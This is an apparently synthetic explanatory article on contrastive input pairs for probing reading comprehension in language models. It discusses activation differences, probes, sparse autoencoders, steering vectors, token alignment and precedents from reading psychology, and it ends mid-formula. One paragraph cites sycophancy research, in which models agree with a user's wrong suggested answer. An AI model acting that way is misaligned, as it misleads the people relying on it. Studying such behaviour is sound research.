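# Contrastive inputs for probing comprehension in language models

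## Comparing activations with and without the answer

A language model computes a probability for every word that might come next in a text. Contrastive inputs are pairs of texts that differ in only one respect. In experiments on reading comprehension, one text supplies the answer to a question and the other does not. The experimenter runs the model on both texts and compares its activations, the numbers it computes on the way to its output. The parts of the model where the activations differ are candidates for the parts responsible for comprehension. Comprehension is defined operationally here, as a representation of what a text says that persists when the text is reworded, changes when the facts change, and supports inferences the text does not state.

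Differences in activations between texts with and without the answer are only candidate signs of comprehension, because a text that supplies an answer usually also contains the answer's words. A model can pick out and repeat a word without working out anything about the surrounding passage, and its activations will still differ between the two texts.

In an invented example of the problem, the question is "At what hour did Ines arrive?" Every version of the passage begins "The museum closes at five," and only the second sentence varies.

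| Version | Second sentence | Hour inferable | Hour stated | Word "six" present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Ines arrived an hour after it closed. | yes | no | no |
| B | Ines arrived some time after it closed, at six. | no | yes | yes |
| C | Ines arrived an hour after it closed, at six. | yes | yes | yes |
| D | Ines arrived some time after it closed. | no | no | no |
| E | Ines arrived some time after it closed, with six friends. | no | no | yes |

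Version A gives the answer only to a reader who adds an hour to the closing time and assumes the museum kept its usual hours that day. Version B states the hour outright. Version C lets the reader either work out the answer or read it directly, and Version D allows neither. Version E brings back the word "six" but applies it to Ines's friends, so it doesn't give the answer. Because Ines is fictional, a model can't have learned her arrival time in training, whereas it might recall the answer to a question about a famous battle.

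### What a correct answer leaves open

If a model answers "six" to version C, it may have added one hour to five or copied the last word of the passage, and the output is the same either way. Version A rules out copying because it doesn't contain "six", but a model that picked up only "after it closed" might well guess six, since it is the next full hour after five. Asking the same question with version D would expose such a guess, so comparing outputs across versions is worthwhile, and it is easy to do. These comparisons narrow down what the model could have done, but they don't show which route it took on version C.

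Reading tests with large question sets have the same ambiguity. *SCOP* (2025) required models to answer questions and identify the sentences that support each answer, and counted the cases in which the answer was right but the sentences were wrong. For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the proportion of such cases was more than seven times higher on questions that require inference than on questions that only require locating a statement. *SCOP* interprets this as a sign of shortcuts. That is plausible, but a model could also use the right sentences and then report the wrong ones, and the output doesn't show which happened.

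Questions that a model answers correctly can differ in how stable their internal representations are, and this difference can help predict whether the model stays correct when the questions are changed. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Correct Answers Have Stable Latent Knowledge Support?*, gave 16 models 4,411 factual and mathematical questions, both in their original form and with changes of wording, format, context or language, and measured how much the internal representation of each question shifted. Among the questions that one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had answered correctly in their original form, those with stable representations had an accuracy of 83.8% under kinds of change not used to measure stability, compared with 66.3% for those with unstable representations. The result is a correlation, and the questions test recall and calculation rather than reading.

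Outputs can also understate what a model has computed. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) describes a model with 0.6 billion parameters that answered "yes" on every trial and so scored exactly 50%. The correct verdict was still recoverable. The model's preference for "yes" varied with the evidence but never dropped low enough to produce a "no".

*Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), distinguishes behavioural, representational and mechanistic levels of evidence about a model's cognition. The model's answers are behavioural evidence. Comparing its activations gives evidence about representation, or what information is present in the model. Evidence about mechanism, or how the model uses that information, requires intervening on the model.

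### Inside the model

A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, several dozen in a typical model, and each layer computes a new vector at every token position. These vectors are called activations. As Laubrock (2026) explains in *Represented but misread*, the activation at one position can depend on earlier positions but not on later ones, and the model produces its answer from the final layer's activation at the last position. So if the question comes after the museum passage, the activations on the passage cannot depend on the question. Versions B, D and E share every word up to "closed", so their activations are identical up to that point.

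A layer adds to the vector at a position and does not replace it. The running total is the residual stream. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, write the work of one layer as two additions:

h′ = h + Attn(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

Here h stands for the residual-stream vectors of all the tokens as they enter the layer, and h″ for those vectors as they leave it. The attention step, Attn, moves information between token positions. The multi-layer perceptron, MLP, transforms the vector at each position separately. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the stream as a shared communication channel because every part of the model reads from it and writes to it.

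Each attention step uses several attention heads in parallel. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) divides the work of a head into two parts. One set of learned weights determines how strongly the head draws on each earlier position, and another determines what it carries over from there. Heads specialise in different tasks. A survey, *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), cites a 2019 finding by Clark and colleagues that particular heads in BERT, an early language model, link verbs to their direct objects. The survey also describes induction heads, which let a model copy repeated sequences. If B followed A earlier in the text, these heads make B likely after the next A.

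Researchers describe what an activation contains in terms of features. Ferrando and colleagues note that the field has no agreed definition of a feature, but the word typically means a property of the input that a person can interpret, such as positive sentiment. Researchers usually work on the assumption that a feature corresponds to a direction in activation space, so that the activation vector lies further along that direction when the text has the property. Single units of the network make poor features because one unit tends to become active for several unrelated things.

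A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train to untangle this mixture. It rewrites an activation h as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

z = φ(W₁h + b₁)

ĥ = W₂z + b₂

The function φ is simple and sets many entries to zero. Training adjusts the matrices W and the offsets b so that the reconstruction ĥ resembles h while nearly all entries of z are zero, for instance by minimising ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁, where a larger λ forces more zeros. Each entry of z is one feature. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) extracted many interpretable features in this way from a one-layer model, and others have since applied the method to far larger models. As *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) describes, another language model usually labels the features. It receives texts that activate a feature strongly and texts that do not,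 and names what the first group has in common.

Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of features, lists a feature from Meta's Llama-3.1-8B with the automatic label "concepts and phrases related to comprehension and understanding". The label describes the texts that activate the feature, which are texts *about* understanding. It is not evidence that the feature plays a part when the model processes a passage about museums.

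Features can also change when the meaning of a text does not. Ladner and Althoff compared the 20 most active features before and after an adversarial swap of one content word for a synonym. They measured overlap as the number of features in both sets divided by the number in either. For an SAE on GPT-2, an old and small model, the overlap averaged 0.37 across layers at best, and for one on Google's Gemma 2 2B it was 0.78. Some of the change comes from the models rather than the autoencoders, since GPT-2's prediction of the next word changed for 21% of these swaps.

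A simpler method is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a label from activations. The experimenter collects activations from texts with and without some property, trains the probe on some of them and tests it on the rest. Laubrock applied probes to six base models and their post-trained versions (which developers have turned into assistants), using German texts written by humans and by AI. The probes separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' own answers often ranked them the wrong way round. Classifiers given only words and short word sequences also separated the texts well, so a successful probe may have detected only differences in wording. Ferrando and colleagues also note that an accurate probe shows a correlation between activations and labels, but doesn't show whether the model uses the information.

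A probe is probably a better choice than an SAE when the experimenter can name the property in advance, such as whether a passage supplies the answer. Peng and colleagues review an evaluation on 113 classification tasks in which classifiers built on SAE features did no better than classifiers built directly on activations. They argue that SAEs are most useful when nobody knows beforehand which concept to look for. In a comparison of two passages, such a concept would be a difference the experimenter did not intend.

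### From two runs to a difference

The comparison itself takes little describing. Run the model on version A followed by the question, and record the activation at one layer and one position, say the last token of the prompt. Do the same with version D. Subtract the second activation from the first, and the result is a difference vector. A single pair is weak evidence, since much in it may be peculiar to Ines and the museum, so the experimenter writes many pairs with other people, places and hours and takes the average:

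v = (1/N) Σ (aᵢ⁺ − aᵢ⁻)

N is the number of pairs, aᵢ⁺ is the activation on the text in pair i that supplies the answer, and aᵢ⁻ is the activation on the text that does not. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) gives the same formula for pairs of responses to one prompt. Averaging suppresses differences that vary at random from pair to pair, but not a difference that all the pairs share. If every text that supplies the answer says "an hour" and every text that does not says "some time", v still contains the difference between those phrases.

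Instead of averaging, an experimenter can train a probe to distinguish the two kinds of run, or list the SAE features whose values differ most. *Explanations that Transfer* (2026) used the second method on a medical retrieval model, which ranks passages by their relevance to a query. One passage contained the answer, a schedule of blood lipid and liver function tests every three months, but did not use the words "laboratory" or "monitoring". The features for those two concepts stayed at zero, and the passage ranked twenty-third. Version A of the museum passage could have the same problem, because it supplies the hour without using the word for it. A feature that separates B from D may be active only for the word "six", and version E is included to detect this.

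### Where the designs come from

Several groups have made comparisons of this kind while studying other questions. Research on answerability aims to detect when a passage lacks the information needed to answer a question. *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (2025) looks for a single direction that marks such cases, and *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) trains probes on the last token of the prompt. In research on sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with a user's opinion, the prompt includes an answer along with the question, and that answer is often wrong. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) subtracts activations on neutral prompts from activations on prompts in which the user suggests a wrong answer. Work on knowledge conflicts uses passages that contradict what the model learned in training, and *Which Knowledge Should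 LLMs Trust?* (2026) derives a direction that shifts a model between relying on the passage and relying on memory. Studies of copying heads, sparse features and story comprehension have used other designs.

"Contrastive" has another, easily confused meaning in this field. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (2022) uses the term for explanations of why a model produced one word instead of another. These explanations compare two possible outputs for the same input.

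There appears to be no standard, named protocol for locating comprehension. The closest to one is Contrastive Activation Addition, which *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) also calls "difference in means" steering. The method collects activations at the final token over two contrasting sets of inputs, then subtracts one mean from the other. Its purpose is to change behaviour. As *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) explains, the experimenter adds the resulting vector to the residual stream while the model runs, and the remaining layers process the altered state. Researchers commonly build the pairs from one prompt with two opposite answers, which in multiple-choice form are just "(A)" and "(B)". In a reading experiment, the question stays fixed and the passage changes, often in length as well as content. The method does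 not specify what should replace the answer in the passage that lacks it.

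## What counts as comprehension

The right replacement for the answer depends on which part of reading the experimenter wants to isolate. Version E of the museum passage keeps the word "six" but removes the answer, so it comes closer to isolating meaning than version D, which removes both. Psychologists who study reading faced this choice decades before language models existed and developed tests that separate memory for a text's wording from memory for its content.

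### Three levels of a text

Kintsch and van Dijk (1978) proposed a model in which a reader works through a text sentence by sentence and condenses its meaning into a gist. In a 1983 book, they distinguished three levels at which a reader can represent a text. The surface level holds the exact words and phrases. The textbase holds the text's stated meaning as a set of propositions, which are roughly single claims. The situation model represents the situation the text describes and connects it to what the reader already knows.

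The boundary between the textbase and the situation model is not sharp. Graesser and Zwaan count a few inferences as part of the textbase, because a text would be incoherent without them. They also note that readers usually remember the exact wording of only the most recent clause.

Recognition experiments can separate the levels. Participants read a text, then see a series of test sentences and say for each one whether it appeared in the text. For version A of the museum passage, in which the museum closes at five and Ines arrives an hour after it closed, the test sentences might be these:

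| Test sentence | Type | Matches wording | Matches textbase | Matches situation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines arrived an hour after it closed. | verbatim | yes | yes | yes |
| Ines came an hour after it closed. | reworded | no | yes | yes |
| Ines arrived at six. | inferable | no | no | yes |
| Ines bought a postcard. | new | no | no | no |

Kintsch, Welsch and colleagues (1990), in *Sentence Memory*, analysed an experiment of this kind with 18 short texts about routine events, such as going to the movies. The experimenters chose routine events because they could predict what situation model a reader would build. Each text had three versions, so some readers had seen a given test sentence verbatim, others had seen it reworded, and the rest could only infer it from the text. One group took the test immediately, and three others took it after 40 minutes, two days or four days.

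Each level is measured by the difference in how often readers accept two kinds of sentence. Verbatim minus reworded measures memory for wording, reworded minus inferable measures the textbase, and inferable minus new measures the situation model. Readers were told to accept only sentences they had seen, so someone who accepts "Ines arrived at six" is making a mistake. This mistake is evidence that the reader built a situation model. Memory at the three levels faded at different rates, which is a good reason to treat them as distinct.

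Yang, Perfetti and Schmalhofer used a similar series of conditions in *Event-Related Potential Indicators of Text Integration Across Sentence Boundaries*, measuring the brain's electrical response to a target word at the start of a second sentence. The first sentence contained a form of that word, a paraphrase of it, a situation from which a reader could infer what it referred to, or nothing related to it. Because the target word is always the same, any difference in the response must come from what preceded it, an advantage that carries over to language models.

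### A passage with and without its topic

The closest precedent in human research for the with-and-without comparison is an experiment that the psychologists John Bransford and Marcia Johnson published in 1972. They played listeners a passage that explains how to wash clothes without naming the task. Psychology Rocks' *Bransford and Johnson (1972)* reproduces part of the text, including the advice that "it is better to do too few things at once than too many".

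InThinking, a website for psychology teachers, describes an experiment in which three groups listened to a passage about washing clothes. One group of 17 never learned the topic, another group of 17 learned it after the passage, and a group of 18 read it beforehand. Everyone took the test at the same time, and only the answer booklets differed. The listeners rated their comprehension from 1 to 7 and then wrote down as much of the passage as they could remember. Knowing the topic in advance greatly improved recall.

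Another experiment from the same paper used an obscure passage about balloons and gave listeners a picture instead of the topic. According to Nailib's *The Power of Context in Text Comprehension Bransford & Johnson's Study*, listeners who saw the picture first recalled 8.0 ideas on average. Those who never saw it recalled 3.6, as did those who saw it only afterwards. Listeners who heard the passage twice without the picture recalled 3.8, and those who first saw a picture of the same objects in a different arrangement recalled 4.0.

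These conditions rule out several simple explanations. More exposure to the words made almost no difference. Guessing from the picture to fill gaps in memory does not explain the benefit, because the group that saw the picture afterwards could have guessed in the same way, yet it gained nothing. The rearranged picture helped very little. It gave listeners the objects without the relations between them, much as version E gives the word "six" without the answer.

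The design needs changes before it can be used with language models. A topic given after the passage cannot affect a model's activations on the passage. But the model can still draw on every word of the passage when it processes the tokens after the topic, whereas a listener cannot replay the tape. A model might therefore do as well with the topic after the passage as before it. Stating the topic also adds words such as "washing" and "clothes" to the input, and these will alter the activations whether or not they help the model understand the passage. A false topic of the same length would therefore be a better comparison than no topic.

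### Positions on machine understanding

Bransford and Johnson could assume that their listeners were capable of understanding, but whether language models are capable of it is disputed. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, describe a deflationary view on which models rely entirely on superficial statistics about which words follow which, and have no grasp of concepts, facts or principles. They compare a model that works this way to Blockhead, a machine imagined by the philosopher Ned Block that seems intelligent only because it looks up its replies in a gigantic table.

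The works they cite for the deflationary view include a 2020 paper by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* (Denning, Guo and colleagues, 2025) cites the same paper for a somewhat different objection, that models have no knowledge linking words to experience outside language. Testing the two objections requires different evidence. A model with no experience of museums could still keep an accurate record of who arrived when, and an experiment on its activations could find that record. But no comparison between two texts could show that the model's words are connected to the world, so the operational definition of comprehension bears only on the first objection.

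Beckmann and Queloz start from the idea that to understand something is to grasp how its parts are connected. They distinguish three tiers of understanding in models. At the lowest tier, conceptual understanding, a model has a single feature for something that texts describe in many ways. Their main example is a feature that Templeton and colleagues (2024) found in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. The feature is active for text about the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, for images of the bridge, and for phrases such as "the colored bridge in SF". It reaches its highest values only when the bridge appears in the input, so it isn't a feature for bridges or landmarks in general.

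A sceptic can reply that any system that predicts text well will contain quantities that correlate with the text's subject. Beckmann and Queloz therefore also require that a feature play a causal role in the model's behaviour. When Templeton and colleagues fixed the bridge feature at ten times its normal maximum, the model produced text identifying itself as the bridge. This is good evidence that the feature can drive the output, but weaker evidence about what it contributes in ordinary use, because the value was so extreme.

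The next tier is state-of-the-world understanding, in which a model connects features to represent particular facts, such as that Michael Jordan is a basketball player, and tracks changes in those facts. The highest tier is principled understanding, in which a compact rule replaces many memorised facts. Beckmann and Queloz cite grokking, in which a model appears for a long time only to memorise its training examples. Then it abruptly begins to solve new ones, and its internal complexity usually falls.

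Comprehension of a passage belongs mostly to the middle tier, since the passage states particular facts. But this tier includes both facts a model learned in training, such as one about Michael Jordan, and facts it has just read, such as one about Ines. A test of reading comprehension needs to distinguish the two. The more useful part of the framework is the argument that crude and sophisticated mechanisms coexist in one model. On this argument, it is better to ask which mechanism a model uses for a given task than whether language models in general understand.

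### Evidence that models track situations

Understanding a single sentence means working out who did what to whom. Denning and colleagues took 94 sentences such as "The lawyer saved the author" and measured how similar each one's activations were to those of a passive version with the same meaning ("The author was saved by the lawyer") and a version with the same grammatical form but the reverse meaning ("The author saved the lawyer"). In all four models (BERT, GPT-2 Small, Llama 2 and Persimmon), the original was closer to the reversed sentence than to the passive one. About 120 people also rated the similarity of such pairs, and their ratings were higher for the original and the passive.

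Overall similarity can miss information about roles if only a few entries of the activation vector encode it and the rest reflect grammar. Denning and colleagues therefore trained linear classifiers to judge whether two sentences assigned the same roles. They used 1,200 sentences in 12 grammatical forms and tested each classifier on forms absent from its training data. Accuracy was mostly below 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. Some attention heads in BERT gave much better results. A classifier that received only the best head's attention weights, the numbers that determine how strongly one word draws on another, reached 79%.

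The low accuracy on activations may be due partly to the test, which gave the classifier the difference between the two activations. Suppose one direction in the model represented which of two people acted. The difference along that direction would be zero if the roles matched and either positive or negative if they were reversed, and a linear classifier can't separate zero from values on both sides of it. This is probably not the whole explanation, because the same type of classifier succeeded on attention weights. The similarity results, which don't depend on a classifier, are a reason for caution about subtracting whole activations. In these models, which date from 2018 to 2023, changing the grammar altered the activations more than reversing the meaning did.

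In a longer text, a reader also has to keep track of things as they move. In *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, Drożdż and Heilbron (2026) tested people and models on short stories about tidying a room. In one of the simpler stories, Lila puts a bookmark into a bag and then moves it to a drawer, and the question is where the bookmark is. The hardest stories that people read involved three objects and three locations. The 48 participants had 40 seconds to read each story and 15 seconds to answer.

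Human accuracy on open questions fell from 87.2% on the simplest stories to 65.0% on the hardest, even though the analysis left out participants who scored below 50% overall. Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters) and Qwen 2.5 (72 billion) stayed close to perfect. In a second format, a model only had to give the correct continuation of a story a higher probability than an incorrect one. On this measure, a 410-million-parameter model from the open Pythia family matched people choosing between two options. Replacing familiar words with invented ones, such as "ring" with "rint", changed accuracy by no more than three percentage points, so the models weren't relying on knowledge of where people keep rings.

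These scores are less informative than they seem, because the answer is always a word in the story. In every sample story that Drożdż and Heilbron print for the open questions, a reader can answer by finding the last sentence that mentions the object and copying the container it went into. This is harder than repeating the story's last container, since the reader must match an object to a container, but it doesn't require keeping track of the whole room. In the simplest sample story with two continuations, the wrong one has Dora take the photo from a drawer that the story has never mentioned, so a preference for repeated words would be enough to choose correctly. Their introduction contains a more demanding example, in which someone removes a key from a box that contained nothing else. A reader knows without being told that the box is now empty, but the test questions are only about where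 objects are.

Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026), in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, asked a wider range of questions about 192 passages in which one character puts an object somewhere and another moves it. They tested the OLMo 2 family at successive points in training. The 13-billion-parameter version learned to report both where the object started and where it ended up, which is fairly strong evidence that it tracked the object. The two questions have different answers, and the passages varied which location came first and which came last, so a fixed preference for either position would not produce both answers.

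The same model correctly identified who had moved the object but not who had first put it in place. Rivière and colleagues conclude that its representation of the situation is incoherent. A simpler explanation is that the model favours the character who moved the object whatever the question, since it consistently favoured that character even when the question was who had first placed the object. If so, its correct answers about the mover are no evidence that it tracks people at all. Drożdż and Heilbron's stories could not have revealed this weakness, because one person moves everything in them.

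A contradiction tests whether a model connects parts of a story that are some distance apart. *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian* (de Langis, Öncel and colleagues, 2025) used 25 pairs of stories, most of them from earlier research on human readers. The stories in each pair differ only in one situation near the beginning. In one pair, Mary orders a cheeseburger in both stories, but the order conflicts with earlier text only in the story where she is a vegetarian.

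Probes on the last token of the critical sentence identified the incoherent story with an accuracy of 80% to 96%, depending on the model. Probes at the end of the story were only 60% to 82% accurate. The six models' own judgements were mostly poor. Qwen2.5-7B rated coherent stories 6.63 out of 7 for coherence on average, and incoherent ones 6.61. Llama 3.1 70B separated them best, with averages of 6.47 and 4.61.

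Like the small model that answered "yes" to everything, most of these models computed more than their answers showed. But the probes may have detected surprise rather than incoherence, since all six models assigned the critical sentence a lower probability in the incoherent story. As de Langis and colleagues acknowledge, an event can be unexpected without contradicting anything, and their stories can't distinguish surprise from incoherence.

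The probes were also generally more accurate on the 10 pairs in which an event conflicts with the setting, as when a man dresses in faded jeans for a formal restaurant, than on the other 15, in which a character acts against an established trait, as Mary does. People took about equally long to read the critical sentences of both kinds. De Langis and colleagues suggest that the models rely on general knowledge, which helps with what people wear to restaurants but not with what a story says about Mary.

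They also point to perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. The critical sentence's perplexity rose more when it contradicted a setting than when it contradicted a trait. However, the critical sentences in the setting stories were harder to predict even when the story was coherent. On the 18 original pairs, the contradiction multiplied perplexity by similar factors, about 1.5 to 2.2 for traits and 1.5 to 2.1 for settings. The evidence for a difference therefore comes from the probes alone, and with so few pairs it is suggestive at best.

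### Working criteria

Fluent output does not establish comprehension. De Langis and colleagues quote an example from Schuster and Linzen (2022), "I doubt Michael baked a cake. It's in the oven." Both sentences are well formed, but the second refers to a cake that the first gives no reason to think exists. The operational definition requires a representation to pass three tests, because a shortcut that passes one will usually fail another.

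The first test rewords the input without changing the facts. "Ines turned up sixty minutes after the doors shut" should lead to the same representation of her arrival as version A does. A representation of the wording alone will fail this test. The overall activations that Denning and colleagues measured would also fail, because they shifted more with grammar than with meaning.

The second test changes the facts but keeps the wording almost the same. If Ines arrives two hours after closing, the answer becomes seven. A model that guesses the next full hour after five will still answer six. The test also detects answers recalled from memory. If a passage gives a famous battle the wrong date, a model that represents the passage should register the new date, even if it goes on to point out the mistake. But when a passage states the hour outright, a model can pass both tests by copying it, because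 the copied hour will be right however the passage is worded and whichever hour it gives.

The third test therefore uses a question whose answer the passage doesn't state, such as whether Ines could have bought a ticket at the desk when she arrived. A model can't copy the answer, but it could still guess from general knowledge, since museum visitors usually arrive during opening hours. The question is more informative when the experimenter also changes the fact that determines the answer. If Ines instead arrives an hour before closing, the answer changes from no to yes, so a guess based on what visitors usually do will be wrong for one of the two versions.

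These criteria are hard to apply to a model that passes all three tests for only one kind of story, such as a model that succeeds with objects in containers but fails with the habits of characters. It would be too strict to say that this model doesn't comprehend the container stories, since human readers are also uneven. In a second experiment, Kintsch and colleagues compared readers who knew a subject with readers who didn't. The novices judged test sentences quickly from their wording and textbase, while the experts also used a situation model and took longer, but this difference doesn't mean that the novices couldn't read.

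The model's ability counts as comprehension only with qualifications. If understanding is a grasp of how parts are connected, a model that tracks where the shovel is but not who put it there is missing connections in the same situation. General knowledge might also explain its success. De Langis and colleagues suggest testing models on fantasy worlds with their own rules, where general knowledge would point to the wrong answer. Failure would show that the model had been relying on general knowledge. If it passed, it would be reasonable to conclude only that it comprehends stories about objects in containers. The same restriction applies to anything the experimenter finds inside the model. A direction derived from container stories is a candidate for tracking containers, and it would have to pass the three tests again on stories about people before it could count as a direction for comprehension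 in general.

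## What the difference between two activations contains

An experimenter looking for a direction that tracks containers starts by subtracting one text's activations from another's. The result contains every difference between the two texts, not just the one the experimenter intended.

The difference for pair i depends on the layer l and the token position t at which the experimenter reads the two activations:

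dᵢ(l, t) = aᵢ⁺(l, t) − aᵢ⁻(l, t)

As before, the plus sign marks the text that supplies the answer, and v is the mean of the differences dᵢ over all the pairs. With 32 layers and a prompt of 40 tokens, one pair yields 1,280 difference vectors, so the experimenter has to choose which layers and token positions to examine. When all pairs count equally, the mean of the paired differences equals the difference between the two group means (*The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces*, 2026). Shuffling the partners would therefore leave v unchanged. Pairing still helps, because it makes the experimenter write texts with matching content, and because the individual dᵢ show whether the pairs agree. If the dᵢ point in very different directions, v describes none of them well.

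### What cancels and what stays

Suppose, unrealistically, that an activation has only five entries, each tracking one property of the museum text. The experimenter reads the activation at the end of the prompt, after the question. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Version | Museum topic | Arrival hour known | Word "six" | Words in second sentence | Certainty about next word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
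| A | 4 | 1 | 0 | 7 | 2 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 3 |
| D | 4 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 1 |
| E | 4 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| B − D | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| B − E | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 2 |
| A − D | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Every subtraction cancels the topic. B − D keeps the word "six" and the extra length along with the hour, and B − E removes "six". The table has no entry for the difference between "an hour" and "some time", which is the only reason A − D looks cleanest.

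A difference in certainty remains in all three rows. It is harder to remove than the differences in word and length, which come only from how the experimenter wrote the passages. Certainty depends on the answer itself, because a model that represents the hour predicts what comes next with more confidence.

Averaging over varied pairs suppresses such accidents, but it can also remove information the experimenter wants to keep. If Ines arrives at six in one pair and someone else arrives at nine in the next, whatever is specific to six fades from v as more pairs are averaged. Only what the supplied answers have in common remains, so v could show that an hour was available but not which hour.

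Real pairs differ in more ways than these. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) lists length, syntax, shared vocabulary, answer format and the framing of the task. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) adds topic and writing style, and notes that hidden imbalances can remain even after deliberate balancing. In *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), changes to the surrounding context or wrapper text altered the set of active features more than local edits did. This favours pairs that differ in a few words over pairs in which one passage has an extra paragraph.

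*Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes a less obvious source of contamination, which arises when researchers sort runs by whether the model succeeded. The model had to judge whether one statement follows from another or contradicts it. If the errors fall mostly on one verdict, the difference between successes and failures is largely the difference between the two verdicts, and the vector reflects a preference for a label.

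The table also relies on shared content contributing equally to both activations. This may not be true in a network, because the effect of one word can depend on another. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) made two versions of each film review, one with an added statement that the review was positive and the other with a statement that it was negative. They then ended both versions with the same irrelevant word, "Banana" for half of the reviews and "Shed" for the rest. Because both versions share this word, its contribution should cancel when one activation is subtracted from the other.

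Farquhar and colleagues applied principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, to the differences from Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. The direction separated the banana reviews from the shed reviews, but its accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones fell to 50%, no better than guessing. The most likely explanation is that the model's response to "positive" or "negative" depended on the word that followed. The result was similar when the added text gave the opinion of a character called Alice, which is closer to what real prompts contain.

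### Which tokens to compare

An added answer pushes everything after it to a later position. In version B the question starts two words later than in version D, so the fortieth token may be a different word in each prompt. The experimenter can write passages with equal numbers of tokens, or can read the activations from both runs at the final token they share, wherever it falls. The second option leaves a difference in position, which also affects activations.

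In *Contrastive Projection*, Tuomi (2026) measured the effect of token misalignment in Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model. One comparison paired the inventor Nikola Tesla with a fictional one, Ludvig von Vogelkirche, whose name takes seven more tokens. Repeating the comparison with a fictional name of the same length as Tesla's gave the same finding, so a small shift may do little harm at a late token.

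A difference at the first token distorts the difference vector more. At layer 8, the first token's activation was about twenty times as long as the others, and changing "The" to "the" in one of the prompts visibly rotated the difference vector in the middle layers. Tuomi recommends starting both prompts with the same few words.

The two inputs should also have the same word at the reading position. Tuomi compared a sentence about an afternoon spent reading a novel with one about an afternoon spent watching a lecture. The sentences ended either with the same adjective or with "dull" in one and "boring" in the other. The mismatched adjectives made the difference vector roughly ten times longer at layer 1 and obscured the contrast between novel and lecture until the last few layers. Taking the activations at "six" in version B and at "closed" in version D would cause the same problem.

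A third rule is to prefer tokens at which both runs predict the same next word. "The capital of Japan" and "The currency of Japan" both lead Phi-2 to predict "is", and the difference at "Japan" relates to places on one side and money on the other. One token later, at "is", the predictions diverge, and the difference consists of city names and currency names. The last token of a reading question resembles this second case. The model is about to produce "six" with version B but not with version D, so the difference there may be mostly the upcoming answer. An earlier token with matching predictions is a better place to look for a record of the situation, and using it removes at least part of the difference in certainty.

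Contrastive Activation Addition deals with the problem by randomising. In the version that Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024) use in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, the experimenter reads the activation at the answer letter and assigns "(A)" and "(B)" at random, so that the effect of the letters averages out. A reading experiment can't randomise the presence of the answer word independently of whether the answer is available, unless it includes passages like version E.

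### An answer before or after the passage

Ok and Lee (2026), in *Lost in the Prompt Order*, write the left-to-right rule, by which activations never depend on later text, as

hₜ = f(x₁, …, xₜ)

Suppose the prompt contains a hint, "Ines arrived at six", either before or after the museum passage. If the hint comes after the passage, the difference between the activations in this run and those in a run with no hint is zero at every passage token and every layer, apart from rounding. The architecture guarantees this, so the zero is not evidence that the model ignores a hint that comes after the passage. It is a useful check on the software, because any other value means there is an error, such as a misaligned token.

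Passage tokens can attend to the hint only if it comes before the passage. At those tokens, subtracting the hint-after run from the hint-before run therefore gives the same result as subtracting a run with no hint, and the whole difference comes from the early hint. Part of that difference is due to position, because the early hint moves the passage to later positions. Adding a neutral sentence of equal length to the start of the other prompt removes the shift, but the passage tokens can attend to that sentence too.

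At the final token, the difference is not automatically zero under either placement, because the last position can draw on the whole prompt. Placement still matters there. Ok and Lee gave 21 models multiple-choice reading questions with the passage either before the question and options or after them. Average accuracy was 69.3% with the passage first and 54.5% with it last, close to the score with no passage. When the passage came last, the model had encoded the options without it and had to match the two at the final token. Repeating the options after the passage raised accuracy by 8.2 points.

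The order effect was even larger in FalconMamba-7B (18.5 points), which reads from left to right without attention. It nearly vanished in Dream, a model of similar size that generates text by gradual refinement. Dream can use later words within a block, so the exact zero doesn't apply to models of its type. In left-to-right models, changing a hint's position also changes how the model processes it, so a before-and-after comparison at the final token reflects both changes.

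### Directions and sparse features

Researchers most often average the differences into a direction and score new texts by how closely their activations align with it. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes two alternatives. Activation Addition uses the difference from a single pair, so the direction includes that pair's peculiarities. Another method takes the first principal component of many differences, usually read at the last token. The banana experiment shows a risk of using this component, since the direction of greatest variation may not be the one the experimenter intended.

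The experimenter also has to decide what the direction should contrast. Drechsel and Herbold (2026), in *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection*, distinguish a pairwise contrast between two values of a property, such as "he" and "she" in the same sentence, from a one-sided contrast between the presence of a value and anything else. They write the direction as

d = (1/N) Σ oᵢ (Fᵢ − Aᵢ)

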